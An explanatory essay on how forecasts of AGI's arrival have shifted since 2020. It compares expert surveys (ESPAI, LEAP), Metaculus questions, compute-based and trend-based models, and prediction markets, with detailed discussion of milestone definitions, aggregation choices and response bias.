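# How Estimates of AGI's Arrival Have Moved Since 2020, and What Their Agreement Shows

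## What is being forecast, and how?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats humans at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers have been predicting when it will arrive for decades. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted 2010, and in 1999 he changed the year to 2040, according to *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, explains its method. Since about 2020 most forecasters have moved to earlier dates. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, found that all five groups of forecasters it covered had shortened their estimates in recent years. However, several forecasters moved to later dates during 2025, then to earlier ones again in 2026.

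Estimates of when AGI will arrive are still far apart. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably be able to take over AI research during 2027. A few months earlier, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) put AGI at 2050. Some of that gap is real disagreement about how fast AI is improving, and some exists because the two groups were forecasting different events.

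### A timeline is a distribution

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which a stated AI milestone arrives. For example, an invented forecaster, Mara, gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2028, 25% by 2031, 50% by 2037 and 75% by 2052. These years are her 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 50th, 2037, is her median.

Mara's median forecast for AGI is 2037, but reporting only that year leaves out most of what she believes. She gives a 10% chance that AGI comes by 2028, which matters a great deal to a government with no plan, and a 25% chance that it comes after 2052 or never. She assigns about five percentage points to each year between 2028 and 2031 and fewer than two to each year after 2037, so the years she thinks most likely fall well before her median.

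Real forecasts are often skewed the same way. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the automation of coding a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. His median is five years after the 10% date but more than fifty years before the 90% date. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo kept the median from his own run of the model but widened the distribution on both sides, a change that a chart of medians would not show. His adjusted forecast left a 6% chance that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

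Some published medians also carry a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has questioned the same people repeatedly since 2025. It asked them how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%. The year 2050 is the median *if* that happens, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Multiply through by 0.8 and the chances become roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The year with an even chance overall then falls in the later 2050s. (This is rough, since the medians of a panel's separate answers do not strictly multiply.)

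### The milestones

People who talk about "timelines" often have different events in mind. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) lists six in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including the arrival of a system with particular capabilities, some impact on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. Nearly all published forecasts concern capabilities. The milestones below run roughly from easiest to hardest.

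The first milestone in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), is reached when the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This also requires what the forecasters call research taste, which is skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them.

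Metaculus, a website that collects and combines forecasts, hosts two well-known questions. The easier one is about when a "weakly general" system will arrive, and its tests include a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game. The harder one, written by Matthew Barnett (2020), is about the first "general AI system", and its tests include a long conversation with hostile judges and the assembly of a model car. In October 2025 the site's combined forecast was August 2027 for the easier question and October 2033 for the harder one.

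LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

In their charts, the AI Futures Project's forecasters use "AGI" to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a system that equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work. For modelling, they use the more concrete test of whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

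The last two milestones come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same standard to every occupation. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service.

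| Milestone | Physical work? | Long projects? | Limit on cost or computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | No | Yes | 5% of the company's computing power |
| SAR | No | Yes | 1% of the company's computing power for research taste |
| Metaculus, general AI | Yes | No | None |
| LEAP's AGI | No | Yes | At most five times the cost of human labor |
| TED-AI | No | Yes | Half of US AI computing power for any tenth of the jobs |
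| HLMI | Yes | Yes | Cheaper than human workers |
| FAOL | Yes | Yes | Cheaper than human workers |

The order is open to dispute, especially for Metaculus's general question. 80,000 Hours calls its definition both too strict and too lax. It requires robotics, which lags behind other abilities, so an AI could do every remote job in the economy and still fail. But the criteria don't cover long projects or new scientific insight, so another AI could pass and be unable to do most remote jobs. LEAP's AGI and TED-AI are also hard to rank. LEAP's definition requires less skill (that of a very good professional, where TED-AI must match the top experts), but it covers every non-physical occupation, while the concrete test for TED-AI exempts 5% of remote jobs. Respondents in 2023 put HLMI at 2047 and FAOL at 2116, though the two should arrive at about the same time because an occupation is more or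 less a set of tasks. The gap may come from the wording of the questions.

Forecasts also differ in what counts as "arrival". HLMI has arrived once it is feasible, whether or not anyone uses it. Metaculus's system must be publicly announced. LEAP's must be on sale, and most of the panel must agree that it qualifies. Some forecasts depend on assumptions about the rest of the world. The ESPAI researchers told respondents to assume, for HLMI, that science continues without major disruption. Since its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project has assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments ordered a pause that delayed AGI by ten years, that forecast would not be wrong, because its assumption would not have held.

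### Four ways to get a date

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) concede in the preprint of their survey that there are no established methods for making these judgments well. Forecasters combine several noisy methods, which fall into four types.

The simplest method is to ask experts. In the 2023 ESPAI, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues answered questions about the future of AI. For questions about timing, each gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% in five years, 50% in twenty and 90% in fifty. The survey team fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points, then averaged the curves. If one of two respondents gives HLMI an 80% chance by 2040 and the other gives it 20%, the average is 50%, so 2040 becomes the group's median year even though it is neither respondent's own median. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey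 forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging involve choices. A more serious concern is that people who know how to build AI may have no particular skill at forecasting it.

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets instead look for forecasting skill first. On Metaculus, anyone can enter a distribution and revise it at any time, and the site combines the entries into a community forecast, which is also a distribution. In early 2025, the forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had quartiles of 2026, 2030 and 2038, with 1.7% of the probability beyond 2199. Prediction markets get their estimates from trading. Manifold's market of the same name uses the Metaculus criteria, and its estimate moves as traders bet against one another. Related projects recruit superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range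 forecasts, mostly on politics and economics. It is unknown whether that skill carries over to forecasting an unprecedented technology decades out. The people who choose to forecast AI on these sites also seem unusually interested in it.

A third family starts from computing power. The modeller estimates how much computation it would take to produce AGI, projects how much will be available each year, and finds the year when supply meets the requirement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training AGI takes 10^30 operations, that the largest training run so far used 10^26, and that supply grows tenfold a year. AGI would then be four years away, or six if the true requirement is a hundred times larger. Moravec and other early forecasters based their requirement on the number of operations a human brain performs each second. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as "biological anchors", instead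 estimated how much computation it would take to *train* something like a brain, and her median was 2050. She also counted better algorithms as extra computation, since halving the operations needed for a result has the same effect as doubling the hardware. Forecasters call the adjusted total "effective compute". Later models add a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

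Trend extrapolation starts from the current performance of AI systems rather than from the brain. The most-used trend is the time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes with a stated reliability such as 50% or 80%. Forecasters decide what horizon would amount to the milestone, then extend the trend to find the date when AI would reach it. They can do the same with revenue. In late 2025 the leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, on the scale of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project gives this calculation some weight but admits that there is "something silly" about it, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off. Scenarios are also a form of trend extrapolation. Forecasters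 write a detailed, dated story of how events will go, then compare the pace of real events with it. The best-known is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025.

Few forecasts rely on one family of methods alone. When Lifland ran his group's model in December 2025, it gave a median of late 2030, but he moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. That adjustment is expert judgment and is about as large as many of the forecast changes that make news.

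### Two ways to measure a shift

A forecaster who says "2050" in 2020 and "2050" again in 2026 has cut the years remaining from 30 to 24 without changing the date. One who always says "30 years away" moves the date from 2050 to 2056 over the same period while appearing to hold still. The two measures differ by the time that has passed:

change in years remaining = calendar shift − years elapsed

where the calendar shift is the change in the forecast year itself, negative if the forecast moves earlier.

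The time that passes between forecasts can account for most of the drop in years remaining. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports that the forecast for HLMI fell from about 45 years away in 2016 to 37 in 2022. Six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved only from 2061 to 2059. (A later reanalysis made it 2060, a shift of one year.) In other cases, the choice between counting years remaining and comparing calendar dates hardly matters. The Metaculus estimate that 80,000 Hours describes as falling from 50 years to five did so in about four years, so its calendar date still moved some 41 years earlier.

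The comparisons that follow use calendar years, which have a slight bias of their own. If 2028 ends without AGI, Mara has to take the 10% she had given to the years up to then and spread it over the later ones. Her new median is the year by which she had originally given AGI a 55% chance of arriving, or about 2040. It has moved three years later only because AGI did not arrive by the end of 2028. So a forecaster whose date stays the same year after year has become slightly more bullish.

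Forecasts of AGI's arrival have moved a lot since 2020, mostly to earlier dates. This raises the separate questions of whether forecasters moved because they learned something about the world and whether the new dates are right. A forecaster may learn something real, for instance that computing power is growing faster than expected, and still be decades off because their estimate of what AGI requires was wrong. A group of forecasters may also copy one another and land on the right year by luck.

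A forecast can change because of new evidence about AI or because the forecasters revised their model, and a chart of medians does not show which. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its median for the full automation of coding three to five years later, and said that improvements to its model had contributed more to the change than new data. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast sharply earlier. As the biggest single reason, they cited a METR report estimating that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was making progress at about twice its historical rate.

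## What have surveys of AI experts said?

Surveys may be the plainest evidence of how expert opinion has moved since 2020, because they have no model to revise. If the questions and method stay the same, a change in a survey's date means that researchers have changed their minds or that different researchers have answered. But turning thousands of answers into one year takes several steps, and small differences in question wording can move that year by decades.

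AI Impacts has run ESPAI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the first two surveys the team wrote to recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2022 the team invited only a random half of the authors, because another survey was using the rest of the addresses. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, found about 18,500 working email addresses and offered $50 to everyone who took part. Grace and colleagues give these results for the first three surveys:

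| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI, median year | FAOL, median year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Above 15% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed for six years, then became 13 years earlier in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The date for full automation of labor (FAOL) first became 28 years later, then 48 years earlier. The date by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance changed much less, from 2029 in the 2022 survey to 2027 in the 2023 survey.

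Forecasts for narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, are just as mixed. Of 18 tasks that the 2016 respondents had dated, later respondents put 15 further off. They also expected machines to replace surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople later than the 2016 respondents had, but to replace AI researchers sooner. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for 32 tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Most of these tasks were expected in less than ten years, so their forecasts had less room to move than those for HLMI.

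*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey of 296 researchers who had presented at NeurIPS or ICML. Some of them had also been surveyed in 2016, and the team knew of no earlier study that had questioned the same people again about AI progress. The 2019 group expected many milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016, whereas the 2022 group mostly expected them later. With samples this small, I wouldn't infer a trend in the years before 2022. The 2019 survey also set a lower bar for HLMI, which it defined as "human-level" machine intelligence, reached when machines can collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks.

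AI Impacts released the results of the 2024 survey in 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Its subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", suggests that the 2023 jump did not reverse a year later. However, the 2023 survey has received the closest scrutiny.

### How thousands of answers become one year

Researchers who get the HLMI question are randomly assigned one of two forms. On the "fixed-probabilities" form, they write how many years it will take for HLMI to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having arrived. On the "fixed-years" form, they write the chance that it arrives within 10, 20 and 40 years. (Other questions mostly use 50 years instead of 40. The 40 began as a mistake in an earlier survey, and the team kept it so that the results would stay comparable.) Either form gives three points on each researcher's curve of probability against time.

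The team then cleans the data. It throws out answers in which the probability falls as the years pass, which is impossible, and if someone writes "2033" instead of a number of years, it records the answer as ten. In 2023 it recorded "never" as 100 million years.

Next, a program fits a curve to each person's three points. The team uses the gamma distribution, a family of smooth, lopsided curves with two adjustable numbers. Write F(t) for the probability, according to the curve, that HLMI arrives within t years. If the researcher gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for t₁, t₂ and t₃ years, the program picks the curve with the smallest value of

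(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot match three points exactly. The miss is often small. In 2023, the median answers for HLMI on the fixed-probabilities form were 5, 20 and 50 years, and a gamma curve can come within two percentage points of all three. But Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts, found some large misses, including a respondent who gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years and whose fitted curve gave it 99.98%.

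Finally, the team averages the curves year by year. For HLMI in 2023, the average of the 1,714 curves crossed 50% in 2047. Averaging people's years instead would not work, because a few answers are enormous. On the fixed-probabilities form, the median answer for when FAOL would reach a 50% chance was 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000 years.

Adamczewski tried other choices at each step. Curves that pass exactly through all three points gave almost the same aggregate as gamma curves, so the bad fits mattered little. It made more difference when he took the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year instead of the mean, and when he pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, treating them as two wordings of one question.

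| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of the curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of the curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median of the curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His calculation puts the FAOL median at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The headline year moved from 2047 to 2073 without any respondent changing an answer. Nearly all of that shift comes from pooling the two questions, since switching from the mean to the median hardly changes the 50% year for either question on its own. The switch mainly changes the two ends of the distribution. On the fixed-years form, the median respondent gave FAOL a 2% chance within 20 years, but the mean was 12% because a minority gave much higher figures. Using the median therefore removes almost all of that minority's effect on the estimated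 chance of early arrival.

Whether to use the median or the mean depends on the purpose. The median describes a typical researcher, while the mean suits someone who thinks any of the respondents might be right, including the unusual ones. Even the mean barely reflects how extreme an answer is. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, a tenfold difference in belief, the mean only falls to 5.05%. Statisticians sometimes prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which would give 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Adamczewski could not use it here because so many respondents gave exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the result zero.

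He says he has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He recommends more firmly that people stop quoting a single year, because it hides how much researchers disagree. When the two questions are pooled, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. Their answers on whether all occupations would be automatable by 2080 or 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%, so very few were close to the average. Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much".

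### How far the wording moves the answer

The HLMI and FAOL dates were more than sixty years apart in each of the first three surveys, not only in 2023, and the surveyors do not know why.

The paper offers several possible explanations for the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The FAOL question first asks respondents to consider four particular jobs, then to name an occupation that they expect to be among the last automated. Computer and mathematical work was the most common type of answer. Thinking about hard cases may lead respondents to give later dates. Some may also think of physical labor when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may be forecasting when companies will replace their workers, although the question tells them to consider only feasibility.

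One cross-check favours the earlier date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they joined it. If each area continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is weak support because human-level performance in one research area falls far short of automating all human work, and the calculation assumes no acceleration.

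In practice HLMI gets nearly all the attention. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that quoted either date. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. People who only read about the survey second-hand will probably never learn that the FAOL question, which asks about jobs, produced a date 69 years later than the HLMI question.

The choice between the two forms also affects the estimates. In 2023 the estimate for HLMI was 17 years away on the fixed-probabilities form and 34 years away on the fixed-years form. In the raw answers, the median number of years to a 50% chance of HLMI was 20, but the median chance given for HLMI within 20 years was 30%. The same was true of the automation of retail sales, where a 50% chance by 2043 was the median answer on one form and later than about 85% of the answers on the other. Nobody knows which form is more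 accurate, so the team weights them equally. The published estimate of 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

The form of the question alone can change the estimate by 17 years, but a 13-year shift between surveys could still be meaningful. Grace points out in *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, that the team has used almost entirely identical questions every time. If the questions bias the answers by the same amount in each survey, the change between surveys will still be accurate. The bias may not have been constant, though, since the HLMI estimate moved by 13 years and the FAOL estimate by 48.

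The answers to the two questions agree much better in proportional terms. The expected wait for HLMI fell from 38 years in 2022 to 24 in 2023, and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 years to 93. Both fell by a little over a third. "The expected wait fell by about a third" therefore seems to me a more reliable summary of the 2023 survey than "13 years earlier", which applies only to the HLMI question.

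Other checks also suggest that the shift is not just an artefact. Among respondents who saw the fixed-probabilities form, a change this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0001 for HLMI and 0.005 for FAOL). In 2023, even the form that produces later dates put HLMI at about 2057, slightly earlier than the 2060 that both forms combined gave the year before. The longer-run movement also appears without fitting or averaging curves. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original paper on the 2016 survey, reports that the median respondent put FAOL 100 years away, in 2116. In 2023 the median respondent put it 70 years away, in 2093. That is 23 years earlier, close to the 20-year shift in the published figures.

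It is harder to say why researchers changed their estimates. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI all came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Yet respondents did not report much more acceleration in their own fields. In 2023, 60% said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in their field, compared with 56% in 2022 and 67% in 2016. They may have learned from progress in language models, which most of them did not work on directly, or they may have been swayed by the public mood. The survey results fit both explanations.

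### Who answers

About 85% of the researchers whom the team reached in 2023 did not reply, which is normal for a survey of this kind. Grace cites a review of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was only about 10%. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't. Researchers who are excited or frightened about advanced AI may be more likely to take part, which would create such a bias.

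The team tried to prevent this. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it offered the $50 to everyone after a trial in which paid invitations got many more replies. Of those who started the 2023 survey, 95% finished it. In 2022 only 73% did, so the 2022 side of the comparison is less reliable. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI. Enthusiasts may well be overrepresented, but there are too few of them to explain the result.

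The clearest bias that the team measured made the survey's HLMI date slightly later rather than earlier. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, but they were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Even if half of all invitees had studied in Asia, correcting for this would make the date only about one year earlier.

The change of venues doesn't seem to explain the 2023 shift either. Respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML made up 58% of the sample that year, and their opinions were very similar to everyone else's.

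These checks cannot detect a difference of opinion that does not follow demographic lines. A researcher who finds the subject of human-level AI silly may delete the email, for example. In 2024 the team gave people who declined a quick way to explain why, and only twelve did. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. So some people do decline because of their opinions, but twelve replies are far too few to estimate how many.

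Even a representative sample of experts can be wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that AI experts had underestimated the pace of progress, though by less than superforecasters had.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

ESPAI draws a new sample each time, while the Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people every month for LEAP, so of the two, only LEAP can show whether a particular person has changed their mind. LEAP's experts are also a broader group. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), lists computer scientists, economists and technologists. The institute also puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public.

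In the survey wave that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a conditional median of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same chance, with a conditional median of 2047.

The three-year gap between ESPAI's 2047 and the LEAP experts' 2050 doesn't show that forecasts moved later, because the two surveys had different respondents and covered different milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute asked this question in LEAP's first wave and had not repeated it, so there was no earlier answer from the panel to compare with 2050. The 2050 figure is also conditional, whereas the ESPAI team counted "never" as an answer. Without the condition, the LEAP median falls in the later 2050s.

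This makes the real gap larger than three years. LEAP's AGI should be the easier milestone, since it requires no physical work and has a looser limit on cost, yet LEAP's experts gave it a later date. They may be more cautious than researchers who publish machine-learning papers, or they may expect their fellow panelists to be slow to admit that AGI has arrived. The institute's definition is also inconsistent. The main text of its announcement sets the bar at the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes a system that beats "top human performance".

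The institute has previously misreported answers to a question about what other panelists will say. For its first report, it described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked panelists what share of their colleagues would pick each one as the closest match to reality. The average expert's answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as the probability of that scenario. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the announcement of the project, correctly objected that nobody had given a probability. A panelist who is certain that progress will be moderate, but thinks a quarter of the panel will misjudge it, would answer 25%, and so would one who sees a one-in-four chance of progress so fast that everybody picks "rapid". The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose that scenario.

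The 80% for AGI does not have this flaw, because panelists did give a probability. But it is the probability of a majority verdict, which could come years after a system first meets the definition, or before any system does if the panel is easily impressed.

LEAP's best evidence that individual experts have changed their minds comes from forecasts of AI's impact. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists forecast where AI would stand by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The share of experts who thought level 8 the most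 likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%.

The panelists were the same people, so changes in who took part cannot explain this shift. It was modest. Most panelists (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The shift also cannot be converted into years, because a panelist can come to expect a larger impact by 2040 without changing their date for AGI. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts, from 7.50 to 7.89, and ended up with almost the same spread of probabilities as the experts across the top three levels.

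## What have forecasting platforms, markets and superforecasters said?

Researchers who answer surveys lose nothing if they are wrong. Forecasting platforms score their users' predictions, people who bet badly on markets lose money, and tournaments recruit people who have forecast well before. These methods work best when questions are resolved soon, but a question about AGI may stay open for decades.

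### How Metaculus combines its forecasts

Metaculus forecasters build their distributions from up to five bell-shaped curves and choose the position, width and weight of each. Someone who thinks AGI will come either within five years or only after 2060 can use a separate curve for each possibility. According to its FAQ, Metaculus then takes a median of everyone's current forecasts, giving recent ones more weight. As a rule of thumb, a question with n forecasters needs about √n new forecasts before the combined forecast changes substantially, or about 44 for a question with 1,900 forecasters.

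Metaculus collects forecasts without anyone buying or selling, so it is not a prediction market. Its forecasters can't give their answers more weight by staking more money, as traders can when they are sure the price is wrong. Each forecaster counts for no more than anyone else who answered on the same day. Being right earns a better score, but most of it comes only when the question resolves, and the site's main AGI question is due to close in December 2199.

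Metaculus has a good record on questions with known answers. Its community forecast had a Brier score of 0.108 on questions that resolved in 2021. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so perfect forecasts score 0 and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Metaculus was only a few years old in 2021, so that record is little evidence of how accurate its forecasts are decades ahead.

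### The two AGI questions

The easier question is older. The Metaculus user Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks for a single system that passes four tests:

- convince judges that it is human in a text-only Turing test, at the standard of the old Loebner Prize's silver medal
- answer at least 90% of a set of common-sense pronoun puzzles correctly
- match a 75th-percentile student on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college-entrance exam, working from images of the pages
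- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen in under 100 hours of play.

The harder question, about the first "general" system, also has four tests. Manifold copied them for its own market:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask questions designed to expose a machine, using text, images and audio
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions
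- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields, with at least 75% in every field
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The system must also be unified enough to discuss the model car while building it, for example. The question can resolve through a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a majority vote by the question's author and two AI experts. The criteria have become slightly easier. By February 2026 the wording no longer required at least 75% in every field, according to a copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*.

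Here is how the two medians have moved:

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | Not yet open |
| August 2020 | | 2032 |
| October 2021 | | 2047 |
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | |
| Winter 2024–25 | December 2026 | April 2030 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Spring 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
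| Summer or early autumn 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| November 2026 | | April 2030 |

The early 2020 figure comes from the Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023), which reported that the forecast date had since moved about 25 years earlier. The October 2022 values come from Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023).

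These dates do not fit the best-known description of the drop, in which AGI went from 50 years away in 2020 to about five. Fifty years from 2020 is 2070, but the general question started at about 2032, and the weak one was at about 2051 earlier that year. 80,000 Hours calls its figure a median in one place and a mean in another, which may explain the mismatch, because the mean of a forecast with a long tail of late dates can be decades later than its median. The general question's median fell by about 17 years between October 2021 and early 2025, a very large change but well short of the 41 years that the description implies.

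The forecast then moved later. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours reported a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year earlier, and the median was three years later than at its low point in early 2025. The median has since moved most of the way back. In November 2026, Metaculus showed a median of April 15, 2030, only 11 days later than at the low point 21 months earlier, so the time remaining until the forecast date had shrunk from about five years to three and a half.

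Most of the movement in 2026 was at the late end of the distribution, which the medians don't show. In late October 2025, the middle half of the distribution for general AI ran from October 2028 to June 2045. In summer or early autumn 2026, when Metaculus put the median at November 2030, the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036. The early end had moved about seven months earlier and the late end almost nine years earlier. Forecasters mainly came to think it less likely that AGI would take until the 2040s.

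The forecast for the weak question has instead moved later since 2023. In July 2023 its median was January 2026, but that month passed and the question stayed open. Some of this delay is normal for any forecast when the event doesn't happen, and some may come from the criteria. No company has much reason to train one of its best models to play *Montezuma's Revenge* under the question's conditions.

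### New evidence or new forecasters?

The Metaculus median can change when new forecasters join, even if nobody changes their mind. In spring 2022, the median date for general AI moved about six years earlier, to 2036, soon after several impressive AI papers. Over about a month, the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354. The newcomers may have predicted earlier dates than the existing forecasters, and Metaculus gives recent predictions more weight. The papers probably changed some forecasters' minds and also attracted people they had already convinced.

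Newcomers explain the later swings less well, because the same individuals changed their dates in the same directions as the crowd. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks named forecasters who have published at least two dates for roughly the same milestone. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Several moved them later during 2025, as Metaculus did, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved theirs earlier. FutureSearch chose whom to include, and some forecasters' definitions only roughly match.

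It is harder to tell how much people's interpretations of the questions have changed, because forecasters may skip the fine print and give a date for their own idea of AGI. Metaculus also asks how many months will pass between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence, and in summer or early autumn 2026 the median was 28. Counting 28 months from September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Adding medians gives only a rough estimate, and only 357 people had answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,900 for general AI. Still, the forecasts are hard to reconcile unless a superintelligence might be unable to build a model car, as the general AI question requires, or many people are not forecasting the written criteria.

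Small movements in the Metaculus forecast mean very little, because a shift of about six months can largely reverse within a season. In Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, copies of the general question's page show a forecast of April 2033 on February 26, 2026 and September 2032 on March 15. Later that spring, the forecast moved back to February 2033.

### What a contract's price means

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens by a stated date and nothing otherwise. If traders think the chance is 30%, they should be willing to pay about 30 cents. A set of contracts with different deadlines gives a rough timeline. In spring 2026, Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, had contracts on when OpenAI would achieve AGI (Solflare, *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*). They implied a 15% chance before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. The remaining 56% covers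 both later dates and the possibility that it never happens, so these prices do not give a median year.

However, the Kalshi contracts pay out if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI itself is the source for settling them. The company could make that announcement early for publicity, or could build AGI and call it something else. A similar Polymarket contract, for an announcement before 2027, stood at 12% in early June 2026, according to ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*.

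Long deadlines distort prices because traders have to lock up their money. Suppose the true chance of some event within ten years is 5%, but a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 20 cents. A trader who knows this can pay 80 cents for the opposite contract, which has a 95% chance of paying $1. She expects to gain 15 cents over ten years, or about 1.7% a year. If a government bond pays 4%, she will buy the bond and leave the wrong price alone. At that interest rate, betting against the event is worthwhile only when its price is above about 36 cents, and betting on it only when the price is below about 3 cents.

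With six months left, the same calculation gives a range of about 5 to 7 cents, so this problem should affect Polymarket's 12% much less than it would a contract for 2035. Some exchanges pay interest on money in open positions, which narrows the range. AGI markets have a further problem, because people who expect AGI to make everyone rich, or to kill everyone, have little use for winnings that arrive afterwards.

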